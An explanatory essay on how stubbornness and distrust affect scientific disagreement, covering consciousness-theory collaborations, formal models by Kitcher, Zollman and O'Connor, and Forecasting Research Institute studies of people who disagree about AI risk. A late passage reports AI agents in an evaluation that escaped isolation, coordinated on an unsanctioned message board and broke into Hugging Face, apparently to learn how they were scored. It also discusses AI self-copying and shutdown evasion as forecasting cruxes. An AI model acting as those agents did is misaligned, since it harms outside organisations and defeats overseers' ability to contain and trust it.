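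Neither camp gave up its theory. Tononi's side said the results supported two of its three predictions and that the third had probably failed because the electrodes were sparse. It also suggested that the synchronisation might occur at lower frequencies than predicted, and objected that the analysis had departed from the agreed rules for choosing electrodes. *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, the workspace camp's reply, stresses that several analyses validated key predictions, including ignition 200 to 800 milliseconds after an image appears. The consortium's agreed prediction was a narrower window of 300 to 500 milliseconds.

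Some of this resembles Tetlock's first defence, that the conditions for a fair test were not met. The complaint about electrodes has merit, but Tononi's side had agreed to the method before anyone saw the data. Outside researchers were no more conciliatory. After the first results became public in 2023, more than 100 signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

The collaboration specified which results would count as a failure, but not how far a failure should lower confidence in the theory. Suppose a supporter thinks there is a 70% chance that so few electrodes would miss the synchronisation even if the theory is true, and that they would certainly find none if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.7, which lowers a credence of 80% only to about 74%. A critic who puts the chance of a miss at 10% would think the same supporter should drop to about 29%.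 Writing down these probabilities beforehand would have shown how far a failure should move each side. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, the plan for another consciousness project, goes some way towards this by committing the theorists to registered predictions and a Bayesian comparison of the theories.

Critics doubt that such projects can eliminate theories. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* points out that each project takes years and costs millions, that there are more than two dozen theories, and that scientists routinely revise a theory when evidence goes against it. Ferrante and colleagues had foreseen such revisions, since they tested each theory's claims about the brain and not its mathematical core. They declined to name a winner and left readers to weigh the evidence.

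The opponents have at least kept working together. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests planned in monkeys and mice, and its co-authors include Tononi and Lionel Naccache, a leading workspace theorist. Animal experiments allow denser recording, so they can check whether the missing synchronisation resulted from too few electrodes. If it is still missing, that explanation will no longer hold.

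AI may make it easier to find a decisive test. In *Controversial stimuli*, Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte (2020) used a computer to generate images that rival models of human vision would classify differently, then asked people what they saw. Ordinary images hardly distinguished the models because most of them gave the same answers. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments, and suggested using it to try out experimental designs before recruiting participants. Opponents could use such tools to discover early that they predict the same result from a proposed experiment. But both methods need theories precise enough to produce predictions, and a simulated participant may share the errors of the data that trained it. Opponents would still have to agree, before seeing the result, on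 how much it should change their views.

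## Can stubborn researchers help a field find the truth?

The consciousness researchers who kept their theories after unwelcome results may have helped their field. Many good theories look weak at first, and somebody has to keep working on them until they improve. The philosopher Karl Popper, best known for arguing that scientists should try to refute their theories, wrote in 1975 that "a limited amount of dogmatism is necessary for progress". He thought scientists could judge the strength of competing theories only if people defended the old ones tenaciously.

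Kuhn argued in 1977 that science depends on reasonable people disagreeing. Before a field accepts a new theory, some of its members test it for years while others keep working within the old one. If all scientists applied the same rule to the same evidence, they would make the same choice at the same time, and this period of testing would never happen.

Both arguments are about how stubbornness affects a field, and neither shows that stubborn people reason well. A researcher may be far too confident in a theory and still be useful to colleagues who are right to doubt it.

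### Dividing researchers between rival theories

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Philip Kitcher (1990) modelled this idea mathematically. He imagined that one morning in 1787 the evidence favoured the old phlogiston theory of combustion over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 51% to 49%, and that an experiment at noon reversed the figures. If every chemist followed the evidence, the whole field would switch from phlogiston to the new chemistry at noon. With the evidence so finely balanced, it would be better for some chemists to work on each.

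Kitcher thought this could justify some famous holdouts. Joseph Priestley was probably unreasonable to defend phlogiston for as long as he did, but chemistry lost little by having a few people keep trying to make the theory work. Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory of continental drift when most geologists rejected it and geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents.

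To work out the best division, Kitcher considered two methods of solving a problem and gave each a chance of success that rises with the number of people using it:

chance of success with n researchers = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance that a method would succeed with unlimited researchers, and k is how quickly adding researchers raises its chance of success. For simplicity, he assumed that the two methods can't both succeed. Suppose a field has 20 researchers, k is 0.2, and p is 60% for one method and 30% for the other.

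| What researchers do | Using the likelier method | Using the other method | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choose the likelier method | 20 | 0 | 59% |
| Compete for a prize | 15 | 5 | 76% |
| Divide in the best way for the field | 12 | 8 | 78.5% |

The first few people to try the method less likely to work achieve far more than a twentieth person added to the likelier one. A smaller field has less reason to divide, and if it has only three researchers, all of them should use the likelier method.

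The middle row shows how selfish motives can help. Kitcher assumed that if a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of winning the prize. When all 20 researchers use the method more likely to succeed, each has about a 3% chance of winning, and the first to switch would have about 5%. Researchers therefore keep switching until nobody can gain by it, which in this example leaves them divided between the methods in close to the best way for the field.

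Nobody in this example is stubborn, however, because even the five people using the less likely method know it is less likely to work. A field needs people to pursue neglected theories, but those people don't have to believe them. Martins (2015) goes further in *Thou shalt not take sides*, arguing that researchers should only assign probabilities to ideas about how the world works and never take sides, because defending a belief makes people worse at judging it. Researchers who followed this advice could still divide their work if funders or prizes encouraged them to. Where such incentives are weak, people may keep working on a theory only because they are personally invested in it, and Kitcher lists this investment among the motives that can help a field.

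Kitcher's calculation also requires researchers to know a lot, including each method's chance of success and how many people are already using it. The philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon found that slightly weakening two key assumptions led to qualitatively different behaviour, according to Weisberg's project summary, *Division of Cognitive Labor*. Kitcher's model is therefore better support for the idea that a field can benefit from disagreement than for the idea that real incentives produce the right amount of disagreement.

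### How early bad luck can mislead a field

In many fields, researchers learn about a theory only while somebody is working on it. If everyone abandons it too early, no new evidence will correct the mistake. Zollman illustrates this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* with four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses whichever treatment seems more promising and shares the results with the others.

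Suppose the new treatment is better, but the two people who try it both get disappointing results. Each result had a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so its likelihood ratio is two thirds. All four researchers apply Bayes' rule correctly to both results.

| Researcher | Credence that the new treatment is better | Treatment used | Credence after hearing both results |
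|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | Old | 18% |
| B | 49% | Old | 30% |
| C | 51% | New | 32% |
| D | 66% | New | 46% |

Everyone is now below 50%, so everyone uses the old treatment. Since they already know how well it works, its results can't change their minds about the new one. They have permanently lost a better treatment, although nobody reasoned incorrectly. If the new treatment is better, there is a 16% chance that both first results will be disappointing.

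Poor communication would have prevented this. If D had not heard about C's result, D's credence would have fallen only to 56%, and D would have run another experiment. Stubbornness would also have prevented it. If D had started at 90%, the two results would have lowered D's credence to 80%, and D would have continued even knowing both results.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, building on a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In some groups, researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results, while in others everyone saw all the results. The rings found the better method more often but took much longer. When everyone saw all the results, a run of unlucky ones reached the whole group at once. About four times as many people in these groups changed methods after a disappointing round as in the most reliable group of the same size.

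In later simulations, Zollman varied how firmly researchers held their initial opinions. When some began with opinions as firm as thousands of earlier trials would justify, groups that shared all their results became the most reliable, because they no longer gave up too soon and still received enough evidence to settle the question eventually. But when such researchers saw only their neighbours' results, many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that disagreement is useful only if it is temporary. Either stubbornness or limited communication can sustain it long enough to be useful, but combining them can make it last too long.

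Zollman's example is the stomach ulcer. From the late nineteenth century, some doctors suspected that bacteria cause ulcers, while others blamed excess acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and reported that no bacteria lived in their stomachs. According to Zollman, most researchers then dropped the bacterial hypothesis. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren saw it in 1979 with a different stain, and he and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it causes most ulcers.

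If a few more researchers had still believed in the bacteria, they might have tried another stain decades earlier. However, the influence of Palmer's 1954 study is disputed, because researchers may have largely abandoned the hypothesis before then. Holdouts can also help a field only if other people see their evidence and take it seriously. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he could not get his results published, and the Greek authorities fined him.

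Zollman's effect also depends on the question being very hard. In his simulations, the two methods succeeded 50% and 50.1% of the time. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports the same simulations with other values. In groups of ten, with each researcher running 1,000 trials a round, limiting communication raised the group's chance of reaching the right answer by less than two percentage points when the better method worked 51% of the time, and made no difference when it worked 52.5% of the time. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original rates, groups that shared everything reached the right answer 99.12% of the time and needed 20 rounds on average. Groups connected in a ring always reached it, but needed an average of 1,977 rounds.

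The benefit therefore appears mainly when a field is small, its experiments are small and the options are nearly equal. Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that anyone can say which real fields meet these conditions. They also argue that withholding results is a poor way to deal with a shortage of data. A field would do better to have some stubborn or exploratory researchers who keep testing both methods, or to require more evidence before abandoning either, because everyone could still use all the results.

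### When researchers distrust the other side

Zollman's stubborn researchers start with strong opinions but believe the results their colleagues report, which real opponents often don't. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) describes the dispute over chronic Lyme disease, where doctors disagree about whether the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics and whether long courses help. Randomised trials have found no benefit from long courses. But doctors who prescribe them suspect that their critics serve insurance companies or other industry interests, while many of the critics regard those doctors as quacks.

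O'Connor and Weatherall added this kind of distrust to Zollman's model. Everyone still sees every result, but people trust a result less when it comes from someone whose credence differs from their own. They update by a weighted average:

new credence = trust × P(H given E) + (1 − trust) × P(H given not E)

H is the claim that the uncertain method is better, and E is the result a colleague reports. Trust is the listener's credence that the result really occurred, and it depends on d, the gap between the two people's credences:

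trust = 1 − min(1, m × d) × (1 − P(E))

P(E) is how probable the listener thought the result was before hearing it, and m is how quickly trust falls as views diverge. Once m × d reaches 1, the report doesn't change the listener's credence. If m is 2, this happens at a gap of 50 percentage points.

Suppose one researcher is 60% confident that the uncertain method is the better version, and another is 30% confident. The better version would succeed 60% of the time and the worse version 40%. The first researcher tries the method ten times, gets seven successes, and becomes 88% confident. With full trust, the second would move to 68%, but distrust limits the increase to 15 points, for a total of 45%. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 30 points to 43, and the second researcher will give the next result even less weight.

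Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 40% of groups agreed on the truth, 10% agreed on the wrong answer and 50% split permanently, though these shares depend on which settings they included. In a split group, the sceptics ignore everyone who tests the better method and don't test it themselves, so no evidence can change their minds. The stronger the distrust, the more people ended up with false beliefs. When distrust was too weak for anyone to ignore a colleague completely, groups always agreed in the end, but took two to three times as long as groups with no distrust.

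Distrust is sometimes wise. O'Connor and Weatherall give the example of the research committee that US tobacco companies set up in 1954, which selectively shared misleading results. For honest disputes, such as the one over Lyme disease, they suggest asking neutral researchers to review the evidence, since each side may trust them more than it trusts its opponents, whose views are further from its own.

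People may also reject results that contradict their beliefs, whoever produced them. Gabriel and O'Connor (2026) simulate this form of confirmation bias in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*. Their simulated researchers always accept their own results but may reject other people's. The chance that a researcher accepts someone else's result is λ^t, where λ is how probable the researcher thought that result was and t is the strength of the bias. For a result that seemed 5% likely, the chance of acceptance is 22% if t is 0.5, and 5% if t is 1.

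Groups with this bias found the better method more often than unbiased groups, for the same reason that strong initial opinions helped in Zollman's simulations. As in those simulations, the bias made little difference when the question was easy, and it always delayed agreement. When researchers instead discarded every result below a fixed level of probability, groups often split permanently, and fewer people reached the truth when the cut-off was strict. Even a large bias was useful if researchers occasionally accepted unwelcome evidence, because it could eventually change their minds, but never accepting such evidence usually did harm.

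### Why two careful people can move apart

O'Connor and Weatherall do not claim that their rule is perfectly rational, but they point out that Bayes' rule can produce the same behaviour, given suitable beliefs about when a colleague would report a result. Bayes' rule can even lead two people to change their beliefs in opposite directions on the same evidence.

Suppose a company announces that its new AI system has passed a safety test, but doesn't release the data. Two people each start with 50% credence that the system is safe. The first thinks the company would make such an announcement 60% of the time if the system were safe and 20% of the time if it were not. That gives a likelihood ratio of 3, so this person moves to 75%. The second thinks a company with a safe system would usually release the data, and so puts the chance of an announcement without data at 30% if the system is safe and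 60% if it is not. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.5, so this person drops to 33%.

Both have followed Bayes' rule exactly. Their underlying disagreement is about the company, so repeating the announcement would only move their beliefs further apart. Evidence about how the company behaves, or a test by an outsider they both trust, could bring their beliefs back together.

People can rationally come to trust the same source to different degrees, because a surprising result counts against its source, as Koehler pointed out about scientific studies. Suppose two people each think a source has a 50% chance of being reliable, where a reliable source is right 90% of the time and an unreliable one is right half the time. If the source endorses a claim that one person thinks is 80% likely and the other thinks is 20% likely, the first person's credence that the source is reliable rises to 60%, while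 the second person's falls to 34%. If the source then endorses an unrelated claim that both thought was 50% likely, the first person's credence in that claim rises to 74% and the second person's to only 64%.

A disagreement about one question can spread to others when people distrust those who disagree with them. Weatherall and O'Connor simulate this in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), where such distrust produces factions that disagree about several questions at once. Reasonable differences in trust can produce this pattern, so camps that disagree about everything aren't necessarily tribal.

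### Replacing stubborn scientists

Planck's remedy for a permanently split field is to wait for the holdouts to die. Martins (2009), in *Social Effects in Science Modelling Agents for a Better Scientific Practice*, tested this with 1,024 simulated scientists on a grid. Each scientist repeatedly notices which of two theories a neighbour prefers and becomes slightly more confident in that theory, so scientists surrounded by agreement become steadily harder to persuade. Some also run experiments, which always favour the better theory.

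Without retirement, groups of scientists who supported the worse theory usually survived, unless a large share of the field ran experiments. Martins then modelled retirement by replacing scientists at random with newcomers who had mild opinions and whose chance of favouring each theory matched its current share of support in the field. The better theory could then spread from 1% of scientists to nearly everyone, but only if experimenters gave enough weight to their own results.

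The threshold comes from an experimenter with one neighbour who supports the better theory and three who oppose it. If a share ρ of this person's updates come from experiments, the average push towards the better theory is:

ρ + (1 − ρ) × (1 − 3)/4 = (3ρ − 1)/2

This is positive only if ρ exceeds one third. Below that, experimenters gave in to their neighbours, and replacement didn't help because newcomers mostly adopted the majority's view. Sometimes even the early supporters of the better theory abandoned it.

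Martins's model supports Planck's principle partly because of its assumptions. In the model, agreement makes scientists ever more confident, newcomers always start with mild opinions, and experiments never mislead. Martins (2018), in *Modelling Epistemic Systems*, acknowledges that the grid is unrealistic and that the simulated scientists don't publish. Still, the threshold suggests that newcomers can help a field change its mind only if somebody keeps producing evidence for the new view. That may require some researchers to be stubborn in a different way, by trusting their own experiments even when most of their colleagues disagree.

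### When a decision can't wait

In the simulations by Zollman and by Gabriel and O'Connor, stubbornness improves the final result because the group has as much time as it needs. A field that has to act sooner may see only the drawbacks. Suppose researcher D from Zollman's example works alone, and each experiment is as informative as before. Starting from 66%, D gives up the new treatment once disappointing results outnumber good ones by two, but starting from 90%, D gives it up only once the difference is six.

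| D's starting credence | Wrong after five experiments if the new treatment is better | Wrong after five experiments if it is worse | Wrong in the long run if it is better | Wrong in the long run if it is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 24% | 47% | 44% | 0% |
| 90% | 0% | 100% | 9% | 0% |

If the new treatment is equally likely to be better or worse, the more stubborn D is wrong only 4% of the time in the long run, compared with 22% for the less stubborn D. After five experiments, however, the more stubborn D is wrong 50% of the time, compared with 35% for the less stubborn D. Five results cannot change the more stubborn D's choice, so someone that stubborn who has to decide at that point gains nothing from the experiments.

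Kitcher reached a similar conclusion about choosing between theories. He compared putting everyone on the likelier theory with dividing the field until one theory overcomes its problems and the other doesn't. With some simplifying assumptions, dividing is better if:

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Here q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of the two theories, and p is the chance that the true one overcomes its problems if enough people work on it. Settling the question this way is worth u₂. If everyone works on one theory from the start, the field gains u₁ if that theory is true and loses u₁ if it is false. Suppose q₁ is 60%, q₂ is 40%, p is 50%, u₂ is 6 and u₁ is 10. Dividing researchers between the theories is worth 3 and uniting them behind the more probable one is worth 2, so the field should divide. If acting at once becomes more valuable and u₁ rises to 20, uniting is worth 4 and the field should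 unite.

The result changes if an error can't be undone and does more damage. If uniting behind the wrong theory would lose 40 instead of 20, uniting would be worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 40 = −4, and dividing would again be better. There is therefore a strong case for having people work on rival approaches before an irreversible decision, as alignment researchers do. But the field gains from this only if it can postpone the decision until the work has produced evidence, and only if researchers let that evidence change their advice before the decision is made. Stubborn researchers who would change their minds later can't help with that decision.

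## What happened when people who disagree about AI risk argued for weeks?

In a simulation, the modeller decides how far one person's evidence moves another. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, has tested this with real people who disagree about AI risk. It began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Rose Hadshar, 169 forecasters, split almost evenly between superforecasters and experts, went through four stages of forecasting and discussion.

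The Forecasting Research Institute wanted participants to persuade one another, so it offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and also predicted other participants' forecasts accurately. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, although they often agreed about how AI would develop in the next few years.

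Participants who commented on the announcement gave some mundane reasons. One often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the question by the time it came. Another doubted that anyone could settle such complex disagreements in a comment thread, and a third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. According to another commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. When that many people leave, who leaves can affect whether a group's median moves.

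The numbers may also depend on how the question is worded. In a separate survey of the public, FRI found that people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when it asked for odds instead of percentages. An FRI employee thought the wording would matter less to tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. Even so, a small change in a very small percentage probably doesn't deserve much attention.

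### Eight weeks of argument

FRI designed its next study partly to answer critics who said that the tournament's participants had not engaged enough or had not heard the best arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study, an adversarial collaboration that ran in April and May 2023. (The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025.) FRI recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%.

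The two groups debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics read introductory material on AI risk, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with experts. Every two weeks, members of opposite groups met on a video call, usually with a moderator, and had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. FRI paid participants by the hour.

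| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median risk at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median risk at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Raised their estimate | 5 | 0 |
| Lowered their estimate | 4 | 6 |
| Kept it, or only corrected a typo | 2 | 5 |

After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower number than the least worried member of the other group.

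The two groups changed their median odds by similar proportions. The concerned group's fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4, and the sceptics' rose by about a fifth. Bayes' rule would give changes like these for weak evidence. The concerned group looks much more flexible when the changes are measured in percentage points, because its median fell by five points while the sceptics' rose by 0.02 points.

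Much of this movement came from events outside the discussions. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they had become more hopeful about regulation or public awareness. One of them went from 60% to 30%, more than half of the group's total fall. Another participant credited the discussions, which had led them to give more weight to scenarios where AI takes over without killing everyone.

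One sceptic doubled their estimate because most participants' estimates were higher. Another, who had started at one in 100 million, realised that they saw about a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, and noticed that this meant it was already too low. Someone who follows Bayes' rule can expect to change their forecast, but if they expect it to move in a particular direction on average, they should already have moved it.

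Of the 22 participants, 15 deliberately changed their number. Among scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations elsewhere, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not and 41% said it was complicated, according to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. So the FRI participants were not unusually rigid. They started extremely far apart and made small changes, some of which moved them further apart.

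Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that supports work on AI risk, funded the study. Its staff also recommended reading for the sceptics and suggested many of the concerned participants, and one of its experts took part in a question-and-answer session. The funder therefore had a lot of influence over which case for concern the sceptics heard. Any resulting bias was presumably towards persuading them, and they were not persuaded. The selection of participants is a bigger problem, because FRI chose people who disagreed strongly and could argue well. We can't infer from 11 such people on each side how a typical researcher would respond.

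### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might have failed to understand each other, expected different things to happen by 2030, disagreed about the more distant future, or had different outlooks on matters well beyond AI.

Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the disagreement. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists mostly matched. Concerned participants knew the sceptics thought that killing everyone would be very hard and that the case for high risk relied on theory. Sceptics knew that the other side considered alignment technically difficult and expected companies to have poor incentives.

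The sceptics' version of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on that group's own list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) summary pointed out the omission. This may be the most important argument to miss, because it reverses the sceptics' own reasoning that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them. FRI's own staff judged how well the lists matched. A stricter test would have asked each group to grade anonymous summaries.

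The groups agreed much more about the long run. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. FRI then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
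|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics therefore put the chance of disaster over a thousand years at about 30%, and the concerned group put it at about 40%. These forecasts are surprisingly close for supposedly opposing groups, but the groups were partly agreeing about a different question, since the wider set of outcomes includes deliberate harm that people do with AI and outcomes that humanity would survive. When FRI asked only whether AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. There is also no evidence that anyone can forecast 1,000 years ahead.

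Much of the remaining dispute is about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics thought that a long tail of tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software and that societies might choose not to deploy powerful systems widely.

### How to score a crux

The most original part of the study was its attempt to measure which events would change people's minds. Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Participants then spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four that FRI had developed in more detail. They estimated the chance of each event and the risk of catastrophe if it happened, and FRI calculated the risk if it did not.

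Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and if it does, she would raise her estimate to 28%. Her current 20% has to be the average of her two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is, so if it doesn't happen she should drop to 15.7%:

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

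Whatever happens, then, she will move by somewhere between four and eight points. To compare her with someone who starts at 0.1%, for whom a tenth of a point would be a big change, FRI used a logarithmic measure:

value of a crux = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

D(a, b) = a × log(a/b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

C is the crux, U is the catastrophe, and D measures how much better Alice judges her forecast to be when she moves from an old estimate b to a new estimate a. With logarithms to base 10, the crux scores 0.0045 for her. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.217, so the crux gives her about 2% of the maximum. That was close to the best the study found for the concerned group as a whole among questions due to resolve by 2030, though individuals often had a different question that scored higher for them. A longer-range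 question, about very fast economic growth by 2070, scored about 9%.

A crux can be informative to both sides without bringing them together. To measure agreement, FRI compared each sceptic with each concerned participant, for a total of 121 pairs. The question that narrowed the gap most was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. FRI calls the pair in the middle of the ranking on this question "Blake" and "Yael".

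| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that METR finds the capabilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

FRI combined their two probabilities for the finding by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then:

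0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

That is about one point less than the current gap. FRI's logarithmic score gives a reduction of 5.35%.

One of the best questions that 22 people could find in two months closes a twentieth of the gap. Each person's current estimate is the average of their possible future ones, so if Blake and Yael agreed on how likely the finding was, the expected gap in percentage points would not shrink, however strongly either would react to it. It shrinks only because Yael's probability for the finding is higher than the combined forecast, so on that forecast Yael will probably be pleasantly surprised. The sceptics' low starting point also limits how much the gap can be expected to close, because someone at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%.

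Several frequently debated topics were nearly useless as cruxes. The median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate if the US economy grew by 4% a year until 2030 or if the government required tests before companies deploy AI. Participants also disagreed about what much faster growth would mean. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten participants would have become more worried about AI, eight less worried and four neither. Some thought such growth would show that people can control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that very powerful AI had arrived.

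Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would not have changed their estimates at all. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. FRI thinks participants mostly treated such a change as a sign that new evidence had appeared. That is reasonable, but it produces the pattern in O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations, where people discount evidence from anyone who already disagrees with them.

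### Has anyone met the METR crux?

If METR did find these capabilities, the median sceptic expected to raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, and the median concerned participant expected to stay at 25%. The sceptic's estimate would be ten times as high, but the gap between the two would shrink only from 24.9 to 24 percentage points. FRI expected this crux to narrow the disagreement mainly if METR found nothing by 2030, because the concerned participants would then lower their estimates a little.

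The criteria are demanding because an evaluator has to conclude that models have all three capabilities, after seeing them in the real world or in a close simulation. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong found parts of the wording unclear and noted that, on one interpretation, a large model that depends on specialised hardware would have to do work that takes a team of human engineers.

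In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

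Sceptics had asked for this kind of real-world demonstration, but it doesn't meet the crux by itself. Breaking into another organisation's systems is relevant to acquiring resources, but it doesn't show that the agents could set up working copies of themselves elsewhere or keep running while people tried to shut them down. METR also reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its own models in October 2026. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Although that review covered only one company, it makes it harder to argue that METR has already reached the conclusion the crux requires. The crux looks unmet so far and stays open until the end of 2030.

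The break-in is closer to the event in another FRI question, in which developers try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it seeks power. Autonomous hacking counts as seeking power. If this event happened, the median concerned participant expected their risk estimate to rise to 30%, and the median sceptic expected theirs to rise to 0.2%, so it would alarm both groups but widen the gap between them in percentage points.

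To find out whether the participants changed their views as they predicted, the Forecasting Research Institute would need to ask the same 22 people again. Its later survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, reports that the median expert attributes about two thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI if AI advances rapidly and about 30% if it advances slowly. A group median can't show whether any one person changed their mind.

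The predictions may be unreliable. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered them within weeks because policymakers had begun to take an interest. The group's answers also changed when people had longer to think. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant said that two deadly or costly AI disasters in succession would raise their estimate to 37%. After about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's initial estimate. Perhaps they came to think that early disasters would frighten people into acting.

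### Why so few people moved

Some researchers suspect that sceptics don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. Of these, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar subgoals, such as staying switched on. The experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. The first group tended to know less about AI safety. The survey also asked about "scalable oversight", which refers to ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew the term well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

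Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement. The survey can't establish that, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Familiarity with instrumental convergence also correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, accounting for about 5% of the variation. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

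Field also ran a small experiment. Respondents read one of four short passages, three warning about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and rated the same statements before and after. Their opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of the unfamiliarity theory. FRI's study was a much stronger test because its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it, and their views barely changed. Unfamiliarity may explain why some machine learning researchers dismiss the risk without much thought, but it can't explain why the superforecasters in FRI's study remained sceptical.

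The groups' different priors explain more of their continued disagreement. Suppose both groups had accepted a new argument as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of catastrophe. The median sceptic would have gone from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 50%. They would have agreed about the strength of the evidence but ended up twice as far apart in percentage points. To reach 25%, the sceptic would have needed a likelihood ratio of about 333, and it is hard to imagine a conversation providing one. Rosenberg and colleagues note that participants got little new evidence from talking and reading comments. So the study doesn't show entrenchment, which would require participants to keep disagreeing as much after seeing evidence that should have brought them closer.

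Participants' attitudes to long arguments seem to be the most important source of these different priors. Sceptics tended to see extinction as the end of a chain in which every step has to go wrong. If there are five steps and each has a 25% chance, the total risk is about 0.1%. Concerned participants thought survival required several things to go right. If humanity has to get three things right and has a 90% chance with each, the risk is about 27%. Both calculations could describe the same world and differ only in which outcome they treat as the default. Both also assume that the steps are independent, which is probably false.

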